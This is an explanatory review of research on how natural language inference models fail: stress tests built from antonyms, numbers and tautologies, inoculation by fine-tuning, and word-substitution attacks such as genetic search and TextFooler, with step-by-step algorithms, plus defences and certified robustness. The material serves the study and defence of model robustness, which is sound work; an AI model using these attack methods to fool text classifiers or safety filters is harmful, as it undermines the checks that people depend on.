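ESIM's accuracy varied widely with the type of word. It was 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, but 25.4% on countries, 21.0% on ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and 3.3% on planets. Glockner and colleagues then counted the contradiction examples in SNLI's training data that had the original word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% on test pairs with no such examples, 70.6% on those with one to four, 91.4% with five to nine, and 98.5% with a hundred or more.

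So ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but it needed training examples containing both, preferably several, which is a slow way to learn vocabulary. A child who knows that Mars and Venus are planets can work out that a photo of one isn't a photo of the other without being taught about that pair.

Part of the problem is the word vectors that all these models start from. The usual methods for computing them give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors for "Mexico" and "Peru" are close, almost as if the words were synonyms. The word-alignment model keeps its vectors fixed during training, and its accuracy fell steadily as the two contradicting words became more similar, from 46.2% for moderately similar pairs to 20.2% for the most similar ones.

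Access to the right information didn't always help either. The WordNet rules classified all 60 planet pairs correctly, while KIM, which also had access to WordNet, classified only 3 correctly.

### Sorting a model's mistakes

Glockner and colleagues picked their target in advance. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with the mistakes that a good model was already making. They took the stacked encoder, this time trained on MultiNLI, where it had been the best single model in a 2017 competition. They sampled 100 of its errors and looked for a likely cause of each:

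- **Word overlap (29%).** The model answers entailment because the sentences share many words, or neutral because they share few.
- **Negation (13%).** A word like "no" or "not" leads to a wrong answer of contradiction. For example, the premise says that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* dwindles, and the hypothesis says that people no longer attend it enthusiastically.
- **Real-world knowledge (12%).** "It was still night" should entail a sentence in which the sun hasn't risen yet.
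- **Smaller groups.** Antonyms account for 5%, numbers for 4%, a premise much longer than the hypothesis for 3%, and bad spelling or grammar for 3%. In another 6%, people couldn't agree on the answer either.
- **No visible cause (26%).**

A second sample, from genres that the model had not seen in training, gave similar proportions. Assigning causes by eye takes judgment, and an error may have more than one cause. Naik and colleagues treated the listed causes as hypotheses and automatically generated a large test for each one that a program could reproduce. They left out the ambiguous and unexplained errors, and also world knowledge, because a program can't easily generate pairs that require it.

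### The six tests

Naik and colleagues sorted the tests into three classes. Competence tests check whether a model can handle antonyms and numbers. Distraction tests add irrelevant words to a pair, and a noise test adds a typing error.

| Class | Test | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Antonyms | The venture had justified itself by failure. | The venture had justified itself by success. |
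| Competence | Numbers | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. |
| Distraction | Word overlap | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and true is true. |
| Distraction | Negation | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and false is not true. |
| Distraction | Length | Then he ran, followed by "and true is true" five times. | He ran like an athlete. |
| Noise | Spelling | Then he ran. | He ran like an athleet. |

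For the antonym test, a program went through the sentences in MultiNLI's development set, picked the likely sense of each noun and adjective, and replaced the word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis. This gave about 3,300 pairs, all labeled contradiction. The label isn't always right, since "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" doesn't contradict the same sentence ending in "no". Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs, and at least two agreed on contradiction for 86%.

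MultiNLI contains few sentences with quantities, so the premises for the number test came from a collection of algebra problems. Naik and colleagues kept only single sentences that mention a number and a named person, place or organisation. Three rules then produced the hypotheses:

1. For entailment, change a number and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it, whichever makes the statement true. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750.
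2. For contradiction, either change the number and add nothing (Tim has 750 pounds), or keep the number and add the phrase (Tim has less than 350 pounds).
3. For neutral, swap the two sentences of an entailment pair. If all we know is that Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

This produced 7,596 pairs, split evenly among the labels. At least two of the three annotators agreed with the label for 91% of a sample, and they considered the arithmetic trivial in 98% of the sample.

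The spelling test changes one randomly chosen word of the hypothesis, either by swapping two neighbouring letters ("teh") or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("contractimg").

### Why "and true is true" keeps the label

The three distraction tests depend on a bit of logic. A tautology is a statement that is true in every possible situation. Joining one to a sentence with "and" doesn't change when the sentence is true:

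h and True = h

Adding a tautology to the end of the hypothesis therefore does not change any of the three labels. If the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, so is the longer version. If the premise rules out the hypothesis, it also rules out the longer version, because an "and" sentence is false when either half is false. If the premise leaves the hypothesis open, it leaves the longer version open too, because the tautology adds no information. The same reasoning applies to a tautology added to the end of the premise.

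The phrase "true is true" adds no claim about the world, unlike Jia and Liang's distractors or the trigger "he was jailed". The phrase "and false is not true" adds a strong negation word without negating any part of the original sentence, which is impossible with a word like "nobody" at the front.

Adding a pointless clause doesn't change the label in strict logic, but NLI labels record what people would conclude. People expect a speaker to have a reason for saying something, so the clause might confuse them. To check this, Naik and colleagues had three annotators label pairs from these sets. The annotators' answers matched the gold label for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, about the same agreement as on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Naik and colleagues don't give a figure for the negation pairs.

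The name "word overlap" is a little misleading, because the test lowers the overlap. If all five words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise, adding four new words to the end means that only five of the nine match. The test therefore probes a model's tendency to answer neutral when few words match. HANS, a test from 2019, probes the opposite fault, answering entailment because many words match.

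### The scores

Naik and colleagues tested six models trained on MultiNLI, three of which appear below: the stacked encoder, a group of similar encoders that vote on the answer (the overall winner of the 2017 competition), and a BiLSTM, a plain recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The scores are for genres that occur in the training data, except for the number test, which is not divided by genre. Guessing would give about 33%.

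| Test | Stacked encoder | Voting encoders | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI pairs | 74.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Word overlap | 47.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Negation | 39.5% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| Length | 48.2% | 63.7% | 49.7% |
| Spelling | 51.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% |

The stacked encoder scored lowest of the six models on four of the tests: numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. Naik and colleagues had based the tests on its errors, which may partly explain its low scores. But the other models also did badly, so the weaknesses weren't limited to one network.

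Scores far below chance on antonyms mean the models were systematically wrong. The two sentences differ by a single word, and the models usually predicted entailment. For the voting encoders, this mistake accounted for more than 99% of errors. An earlier version of the paper by Naik and colleagues also includes a simple program that aligns words by their spelling. It predicted entailment for every antonym pair and scored 0%. Wrong labels can't explain scores this low, because if 86% of the labels are right, a perfect model would still score about 86%.

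The antonym errors also add to Glockner and colleagues' finding about training examples. Naik and colleagues compared the antonym pairs that their best and worst models on this test both got right with the pairs that both got wrong. About 90% of the pairs both models got right had appeared in a contradiction in MultiNLI's training data, but so had 57% of the pairs both got wrong. Training on two opposites together clearly helps, but it often isn't enough for a model to classify them correctly.

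No model did better than chance on numbers. Naik and colleagues examined the pairs that both the BiLSTM and the stacked encoder got wrong, and found that 78% were neutral or contradictory pairs the models had labeled as entailment. The sentences in those pairs are nearly identical apart from the quantity. Most of the remaining errors were entailments with "more than" or "less than" that the models labeled as contradictions. MultiNLI's crowdworkers often used these phrases when they needed a false sentence, so the models seem to have treated the phrases as signs of contradiction and ignored the quantities.

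Spelling errors affected the models very differently. The stacked encoder looks up a vector for each whole word, so it has none for a misspelling like "contractimg", and it lost 23 points. The voting encoders, which build their word vectors partly from letters, lost only 5. The BiLSTM doesn't use letters but also lost only 5, perhaps because it averages over all the words in a sentence, which dilutes the effect of one bad word. Misspelling a word like "the" did about as much damage to the stacked encoder as misspelling a noun or adjective.

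### Negation words that produced "neutral"

In the negation test, Naik and colleagues expected "not" to push the models towards contradiction, because they had seen this pattern in their error analysis and because "not" and "no" often signal contradiction in the training data. Accuracy did fall, by about 23 points on average, but the increase was in wrong neutral answers, not wrong contradiction answers.

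Naik and colleagues argue that the phrase "and false is not true" adds a negation word but also several other words that don't occur in the premise, and that the loss of overlap matters more. The word-overlap test helps check this because it adds a phrase of almost the same length in the same place, without a negation. The stacked encoder lost 27 points on that test and 35 on the negation test. The voting encoders lost 15 and 21, and the BiLSTM 13 and 19. For each model, the drop without a negation was about 70% or more of the drop with one.

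The kinds of error fit the explanation for most of the models. False neutral predictions made up 39% of the BiLSTM's errors on ordinary pairs and 83% on the word-overlap test. For the voting encoders, the share rose from 33% to 85%. For the stacked encoder, which lost the most accuracy, it rose only from 33% to 43%, so something besides a shift to neutral must have contributed to that model's drop.

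The negation test therefore mostly measured something other than negation. The breakdown by label shows this, whereas the drop in accuracy alone would have suggested that the models overreact to "not".

### Training on the distraction

Naik and colleagues tested whether models fail on "and false is not true" only because their training data contained nothing like it. They made a second copy of every MultiNLI training pair, added the phrase to the hypothesis in each copy, and trained two models on the doubled data.

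The BiLSTM learned to handle the phrase, scoring 68.9% on the negation test, up from 51.4%, and it kept its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. But when Naik and colleagues replaced the phrase with "green is not red", accuracy dropped to 49.0%, no better than the model had done on the original phrase before this training. The BiLSTM had learned to ignore only the original phrase, much as Jia and Liang's reading system had learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

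The stacked encoder gained less. Its score rose from 39.5% to 49.3% on the negation test and was 49.9% on the new phrase, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

Naik and colleagues argue that people ignore such clauses without any practice, and that a model shouldn't need training on a specific distraction to pass the test. That seems right as a standard for language understanding, but it doesn't explain why the models fail, including whether the cause is the network or its training data.

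### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They compare it to a vaccination: expose the model to a small dose of the test and see whether it adapts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, here MultiNLI, and measure its accuracy on both the original test and the stress test.
2. Continue training on a small number of examples from the stress test, from a handful up to 1,000.
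3. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the examples.
4. Measure accuracy on both tests again, using stress-test pairs that the model has not seen.

If the model now does well on both the original test and the stress test, the network was capable of the task but the original data lacked suitable examples. If nothing changes, the network itself has trouble with that kind of input. If accuracy on the original test falls, the stress test conflicts with the original data, for example because it has a different mix of labels or different giveaway patterns.

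Liu and colleagues tried this with ESIM and the word-alignment model on five of the six tests:

| Test | What happened after a small dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Both models recovered almost fully | Gap in the data |
| Negation | Both models recovered almost fully | Gap in the data |
| Spelling | Little improvement, original accuracy unchanged | Weakness of the model |
| Length | Little improvement, original accuracy unchanged | Weakness of the model |
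| Numbers | Full recovery, but original accuracy fell | Conflict between the two datasets |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, to close more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. The spelling gap was much harder to close. Liu and colleagues built a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter, but it also failed to adapt. The length result means less than the table suggests, since ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that test.

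They left out the antonym test because every pair in it is a contradiction. After a few examples, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction", so the score would not show whether it understood antonyms.

### How ESIM "learned" arithmetic from 100 examples

ESIM closed the whole gap on the number test after 100 examples. Nobody learns to reason about quantities from so little, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the test itself. They found that three rules, none of which reads a number, get 82% of the pairs right:

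1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of the phrases, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise the premise contains one of the phrases, so answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

In these counts, the phrase appears in the hypothesis of the neutral pairs, but under Naik and colleagues' construction rules it would appear in the premise. One of the two papers must have the premise and hypothesis reversed. The shortcut works in either case, because a model can predict most of the labels from the position of the phrase.

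The automatic rules used to create the number test therefore introduced artifacts. This doesn't undermine the original low scores, since models trained only on MultiNLI hadn't learned the shortcut and failed the test. But a high score after training on this test isn't evidence that a model can do arithmetic.

### Learning a skill or learning a test

The same doubt applies to the two tests on which performance recovered fully after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. In the negation test, all the fine-tuning examples end in "and false is not true", and so do all the pairs used to measure the recovery. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the training data had a gap. But Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM had also recovered on the phrase it was trained on, then failed on "green is not red", so a quick recovery may only mean that the network can learn to ignore one repeated phrase.

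Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made this objection to inoculation in *Diversify Your Datasets* and proposed a stricter version, in which the practice examples differ from the test examples in a controlled way. They applied it to BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, for two kinds of inference.

The first was a change of word order, from "I baked him a cake" to "I baked a cake for him". Rozen and colleagues sorted their sentences by length and grammatical complexity, so that they could train BERT on simple sentences and test it on complicated ones. The second was comparing numbers. If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years, did not last less than 5, and may or may not have lasted 8. For these sentences, they could train on one range of numbers and test on another.

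They made the pairs from templates. Crowdworkers supplied several fillers for each slot, and a program combined them, which turned 30 templates into about 600,000 number pairs. BERT had trouble applying the word-order rule to new sentence structures unless its practice set included a wide variety of complicated sentences. It also failed to generalise from one range of numbers to another. Ordinary inoculation could have missed this failure because it uses the same range in practice and test. Liu and colleagues' procedure can show that a network is able to fit a test, but showing that the network has learned the skill requires a second test that is built differently.

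### The same tests on later models

Replacing the network while keeping MultiNLI as the training data gives another check on the diagnoses. If the data cause a failure, a better network should still fail, and if the network causes it, the failure may go away. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran all six tests on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and XLNet:

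| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI pairs | 86.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Antonyms | 64.6% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Numbers | 56.8% | 64.9% | 63.9% |
| Word overlap | 61.2% | 64.3% | 71.0% |
| Negation | 57.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Length | 83.7% | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| Spelling | 79.5% | 85.3% | 83.5% |

The results fit Liu and colleagues' diagnoses surprisingly well. The new networks lost little accuracy on the length and spelling tests, where Liu's team had blamed the model, but still lost 18 to 31 points on word overlap and negation, where the team had blamed the data. The comparison is imperfect because the new networks were trained on huge amounts of other text before MultiNLI. That probably explains their great improvement on antonyms, which they no longer had to learn from MultiNLI's examples alone.

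One of Aspillaga and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on the idea that low overlap causes the errors, at least for these networks. They added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. A single copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy and almost returned to normal, even though each copy lowers the overlap further. Perhaps XLNet can ignore an obvious string of repetitions more easily than one odd clause. The errors on the negation test also differed by model. BERT and XLNet mostly labeled entailment pairs as neutral, while RoBERTa mostly labeled neutral pairs as entailment.

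The contradiction errors that Naik and colleagues had expected finally appeared in large language models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added one of six short statements containing a negation word to the hypothesis in each of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often than before. With three solved examples and a request to reason step by step, its accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. The models' stated confidence was rarely below 60%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on the altered pairs.

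Some of that drop may come from flaws in the test. Logic guarantees that a pair's label stays the same only if the added statement is a tautology. Four of the six statements are tautologies, such as "up is not down", but philosophers dispute "nothing comes from nothing", and many readers would call "history never change" false. If that last statement is false, contradiction becomes the right answer for every entailed or neutral pair that received it, or about a ninth of the test. That could account for up to 11 of GPT-4's 31 lost points and for part of the shift towards contradiction.

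Honda and Oka (2025) reused the original stress tests in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, giving each model eight solved SNLI pairs in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 78% on the stress tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 84%, compared with 87% to 91% on SNLI. Having the models write out a case for each of the three labels before choosing one raised the stress-test scores by one to four points. Honda and Oka report only a combined score, so it's impossible to tell whether antonyms, numbers or tautologies caused the remaining errors.

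The negation in all these distraction tests is irrelevant, so a model that ignored every "not" would do well on them but be useless in practice. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tests negation that can change the answer, using "did not" in short statements about events that a model must judge true, false or undetermined. Of seven small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on all of its tests. The other four scored below 60% when the two statements were about different events, where "not" has no bearing on the answer.

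## 2018–2026: Attacks that swap words for near-synonyms

Some attacks replace one or two words in a pair with near-synonyms, rather than adding words as universal triggers and tautologies do. A person would still give the pair the same label, but the model gives a different one. For example, the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Changing "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis made one model answer contradiction, though most readers would still call it an entailment.

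A word-substitution attack uses a program to search for an edit that makes the model answer wrongly. The program repeats this search for each pair and each model, whereas a stress test uses a fixed list of test pairs. The attack is black-box and uses the model's output probabilities. The search is difficult because there are so many possible edits. If each word in an eight-word hypothesis has eight possible substitutes, there are 9^8, or about 43 million, versions of the sentence, counting the original.

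### A genetic search

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, searched these versions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and makes random changes. The basic move replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
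2. Find its eight nearest neighbours among the word vectors, and discard any that are too far away.
3. Keep the four that a language model considers most likely in that context.
4. Use the one that gives the label the attacker wants the highest probability.

Alzantot and colleagues used "counter-fitted" word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms are close together and opposites far apart. Ordinary word vectors would be a poor guide to synonyms because they put "Mexico" next to "Peru".

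The search starts with 60 altered copies of the hypothesis. In each round, it checks whether the best copy gets the target label. If not, it keeps that copy and makes 59 new ones. For each new copy, it picks two parents at random, with better copies more likely to be picked. It takes each word at random from one of the parents, then replaces one more word. The search stops after 20 rounds if no copy has succeeded.

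The attacked model was simple even for 2018. It added up the word vectors of each sentence, passed the two sums through three layers and reached 83% accuracy on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues took 500 pairs that it labeled correctly and tried to change its prediction from entailment to contradiction or the reverse, replacing at most a quarter of the words in the hypothesis. They succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words on average, about two in a typical nine-word hypothesis. A simpler search that made one replacement after another, instead of keeping a population of candidates, never succeeded within this limit.

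In the runner example, the model's prediction changed from entailment, with 86% confidence, to contradiction, with 43%, the highest of the three labels. Another premise describes a man and a woman in front of a Christmas tree. The model correctly predicted contradiction, with 91% confidence, for "Two people talk loudly in front of a cactus". When the hypothesis was changed to "Two humans chitchat loudly in front of a cactus", it predicted entailment with 51% confidence.

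Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers did not label SNLI pairs, so this result is not direct evidence that the altered pairs kept their labels.

### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaced the random search with a more direct one and became the standard attack of this kind. It ranks words by how much they affect the model's prediction, then tries to replace them in that order.

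To measure a word's importance, TextFooler deletes it and sees how far the probability of the correct label falls:

importance of w = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | text without w)

If the deletion also makes the model switch to another label, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's probability. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
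2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
3. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. Discard candidates whose similarity score is below a threshold.
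5. If any candidate changes the model's label, keep the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, provided it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

One of Jin and colleagues' SNLI examples has the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach". The correct label is neutral, since people also take beach balls to swimming pools. TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", which BERT misclassified. The probabilities and rejected words below are invented to show how the search could reach that sentence.

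Suppose BERT starts with neutral at 80%, entailment at 15% and contradiction at 5%.

- **Importance.** Without "child", neutral falls to 70%, so the word's importance is 0.10. Without "beach", BERT switches to entailment, with neutral at 40% and entailment at 50%. The importance of "beach" is therefore (0.80 − 0.40) + (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.75, so TextFooler tries it first.
- **Candidates for "beach".** The near-synonyms are "shore", "coast" and "sunbathe". "Sunbathe" is a verb, so the part-of-speech filter removes it. The other two pass the similarity check.
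- **First swap.** "Shore" lowers neutral to 55% and "coast" lowers it to 65%. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "shore".
- **Second swap.** TextFooler now tries to replace "child" in "The child is at the shore". With "kid", neutral stays ahead of entailment, 48% to 45%. With "youngster", entailment leads 52% to 42%, so the attack stops there.

### The scores

Jin and colleagues attacked InferSent (the recurrent encoder of Conneau and colleagues), ESIM and BERT on 1,000 test pairs per dataset. They changed only the hypothesis and counted any wrong label as a success. "Matched" MultiNLI pairs come from genres in the training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other genres.

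| Model | Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | SNLI | 84.3% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 57 |
| | MultiNLI matched | 70.9% | 6.7% | 13.8% | 70 |
| | MultiNLI mismatched | 69.6% | 6.9% | 14.6% | 83 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 86.5% | 5.1% | 18.1% | 58 |
| | MultiNLI matched | 77.6% | 7.7% | 14.5% | 72 |
| | MultiNLI mismatched | 75.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 87 |
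| BERT | SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| | MultiNLI matched | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| | MultiNLI mismatched | 82.1% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 86 |

The hypotheses average 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI, so the attack typically changed one or two words. BERT was the most accurate model on the original pairs but was barely more accurate than the others under attack.

These scores are far below the 33% that guessing would give, but a pair counts as correct only if the search finds no version that fools the model. A model that labels 59 versions of a hypothesis correctly and the sixtieth wrongly gets no credit for that pair. The below-chance scores on the antonym test have a different meaning, because in that test the models gave the wrong answer to most of the pairs in a fixed set.

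Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's 95.8% success rate on SNLI with the genetic search's 70%. The gap exaggerates the improvement because the genetic search attacked a different model, had to produce one particular wrong label and could change no more than a quarter of the words.

Two native English speakers judged 100 of the SNLI attacks on BERT. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 85% of the time. The altered sentences scored 0.86 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), and 4.27 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.50 for the originals. Even if the swap had changed the correct answer every time the labels disagreed, TextFooler would still have fooled BERT on about 73% of the pairs. Later researchers questioned whether these swaps preserve meaning this well.

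The automatic similarity check made little difference on these short sentences. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity score from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues think the sentence encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning when a text has fewer than about 20 words. They also found that the share of words changed accounted for 97% of the variation in average similarity on the entailment data, so the score adds little information beyond how many words the attack replaced.

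### Other ways to find the words

Later attacks followed the same general plan but chose candidates or searched through them differently. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compared three search methods. One was particle swarm, in which a group of candidate sentences moves towards the best ones found so far. With the same kind of candidate words, the three methods changed similar shares of the words on SNLI, between 12.6% and 14.8%.

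*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for missing words, which fit the context better than entries from a synonym list. On SNLI, the attack reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy to 7.4%, slightly higher than with TextFooler, but it needed only 16 queries per sentence pair, compared with TextFooler's 60.

In the same comparison, attacks on the premise were less effective, perhaps because premises are longer and each word matters less. When TextFooler could change only the premise, BERT kept 20.8% accuracy on SNLI and 25.3% on matched MultiNLI pairs, even though the attack replaced a third of the words in SNLI and a quarter in MultiNLI. BERT-ATTACK lowered these scores to 16.1% and 11.9% while changing less than a tenth of the words.

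### How rare the harmful swaps are

Even when an attack nearly always succeeds, many synonym swaps don't confuse the model. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random, but changed the same share of words and chose the replacements as before, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 59.2%, compared with 4.0% under the original attack.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined the full set of versions of a text that the permitted substitutions can produce. Nearly every set contained at least one version that the model got wrong, but such versions were a tiny fraction of the set. For about 91% of the texts, the model answered correctly more than nine times in ten when substitutes were chosen at random. A user who happens to phrase something differently is therefore unlikely to cause an error, but an attacker who can query the model usually finds a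 version that does.

*FireBERT* (Mein, Hartman and Morris, 2020) gives an example from MultiNLI. The premise is "So I have to find a way to supplement that", and the hypothesis is "I need a way to add something extra". BERT correctly labelled the pair as entailment, but switched to neutral when TextFooler changed "extra" to "additive". When Mein and colleagues replaced "extra" with its nearest neighbours, BERT kept the entailment label every time. Among the neighbours of "additive", only "additive" itself and one other word produced neutral.

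Mein and colleagues also found that many swaps that fool one copy of a model don't fool another. The BERT classifier that TextFooler had attacked got 2.9% of the altered MultiNLI pairs right. When they fine-tuned a fresh BERT on the same dataset, without any defence, it got 50.1%. That is still well below its 83.3% on ordinary pairs, so the two copies share some of the weakness, but much of it seems to come from chance differences in training.

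Synonym swaps are often specific to the model that the attacker queried, and Jin and colleagues' tests across different models are consistent with this. Models got between 49% and 68% of the SNLI pairs right when TextFooler had altered the pairs to fool a different model. The trigger "nobody", by contrast, worked just as well on a model that had not been used to find it. It exploited a pattern that all the models had learned from SNLI.

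For this reason, a defence that works on a stored collection of altered sentences may not withstand a new search. Mein and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary MultiNLI pairs together with versions containing randomly chosen near-synonyms. Accuracy on the stored attacks rose to 80.0%, close to its accuracy on ordinary pairs. When TextFooler searched again with the new model as its target, accuracy fell to 31.6%, compared with 12.7% for the undefended classifier.

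Their most successful defence also made several copies of each input, added random noise to a word vector in each copy, and averaged the predictions. Accuracy under a live attack rose to 54.5%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs was 74.3%, about eleven points below the undefended classifier's. Some of the gain may come from the noise hiding the small changes in probability that TextFooler uses to choose its next step.

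### A guarantee instead of a search

A model that survives one attack may still fail against a better search. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to prove that no combination of permitted swaps can change a model's answer on a given pair.

Their method, interval bound propagation, doesn't try the combinations one by one. It calculates a range for every number inside the network that is wide enough to cover all of them. For each position in the sentence, it starts with the vectors of the original word and its permitted substitutes, and takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate j:

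lowest_j = minimum of vector(w)_j over all permitted words w

highest_j = maximum of vector(w)_j over all permitted words w

The method then passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. Many layers compute a weighted sum, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b. To get the lowest result, the method uses the lowest x wherever the weight a is positive and the highest x wherever it is negative. To get the highest result, it does the opposite. For functions that never decrease, such as the ones networks apply after each weighted sum, the method only has to apply the function to the two ends of the range.

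Other researchers had already worked out these rules for image classifiers. Jia and colleagues added rules for other operations that language models use. For instance, the smallest and largest possible products of two uncertain numbers are always among the four products of the end points of their ranges. The added rules let the method handle recurrent networks and the word-alignment model of Parikh and colleagues.

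At the end, each label has a range of possible scores. If the correct label's lowest score is higher than every other label's highest score, no permitted combination of swaps can change the answer.

### A two-word example

Take the hypothesis "dogs run", and suppose the correct label is entailment. The attacker may change "dogs" to "hounds" and "run" to "sprint". Each word vector has two numbers:

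- dogs = (2, 1) and hounds = (3, 2)
- run = (1, 0) and sprint = (0, 1)

The model adds the two vectors. Its entailment score is twice the first number of the sum, and its contradiction score is the second number. The example leaves out the neutral label for brevity.

| Hypothesis | Sum | Entailment score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs run | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| dogs sprint | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
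| hounds run | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| hounds sprint | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |

The interval method uses ranges instead of this table. The first word's first coordinate lies between 2 and 3, and its second lies between 1 and 2. Both of the second word's coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The sum's first coordinate therefore lies between 2 and 4, and its second lies between 1 and 3. This makes the entailment score at least 4 and the contradiction score at most 3, so the model predicts entailment for every version.

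The bound is cautious because it compares scores that can't occur together. An entailment score of 4 requires "dogs sprint", while a contradiction score of 3 requires "hounds sprint". If the model added 1.5 to every contradiction score, entailment would still score higher for all four versions, including "dogs sprint", at 4 against 3.5. But the method would compare 4 with 4.5 and couldn't give a guarantee, so a pair without a certificate may still be safe.

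Checking all four versions would be easier than using the method. It becomes useful for longer texts, such as the film reviews Jia and colleagues also tested, which had a median of 10^31 permitted versions.

### Training for the guarantee

Interval bounds on an ordinary model are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to make the bounds narrower, by minimising a mixture of two losses:

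(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss under any permitted swap

κ sets the weight given to the worst case, and for SNLI it rose to 0.5 during training. The ranges covered only the original words at first and gradually widened to include the substitutes.

They then measured accuracy under a genetic attack based on Alzantot and colleagues' method. This gives an upper limit on true robustness, because the attack may miss a version of the sentence that causes an error. They also measured accuracy using the certificates, which gives a lower limit. Both measurements cover all 9,824 SNLI test pairs and allow changes only to the hypothesis. The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors in each sentence and ignores their order.

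| Training | Model | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | Word alignment | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| With random swaps added to the data | Bag of words | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | Word alignment | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| For the guarantee | Bag of words | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| | Word alignment | 73.7% | 72.4% |

For the models trained for the guarantee, the two limits are at most 2.3 points apart, so even a perfect search within the permitted swaps could do little more damage than the genetic attack. The other models' bounds are too loose to prove much, so their low certified scores don't show that they are wrong on nearly everything.

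On SNLI, where hypotheses are short, the main gain was the proof, since the benefit against the attack itself was modest. Training on random swaps, a much simpler method, already brought the better of the two models to 70.8%, about four points behind. On film reviews the gap was much larger, 35% against 75%, because a long text has far more possible versions than random examples can cover.

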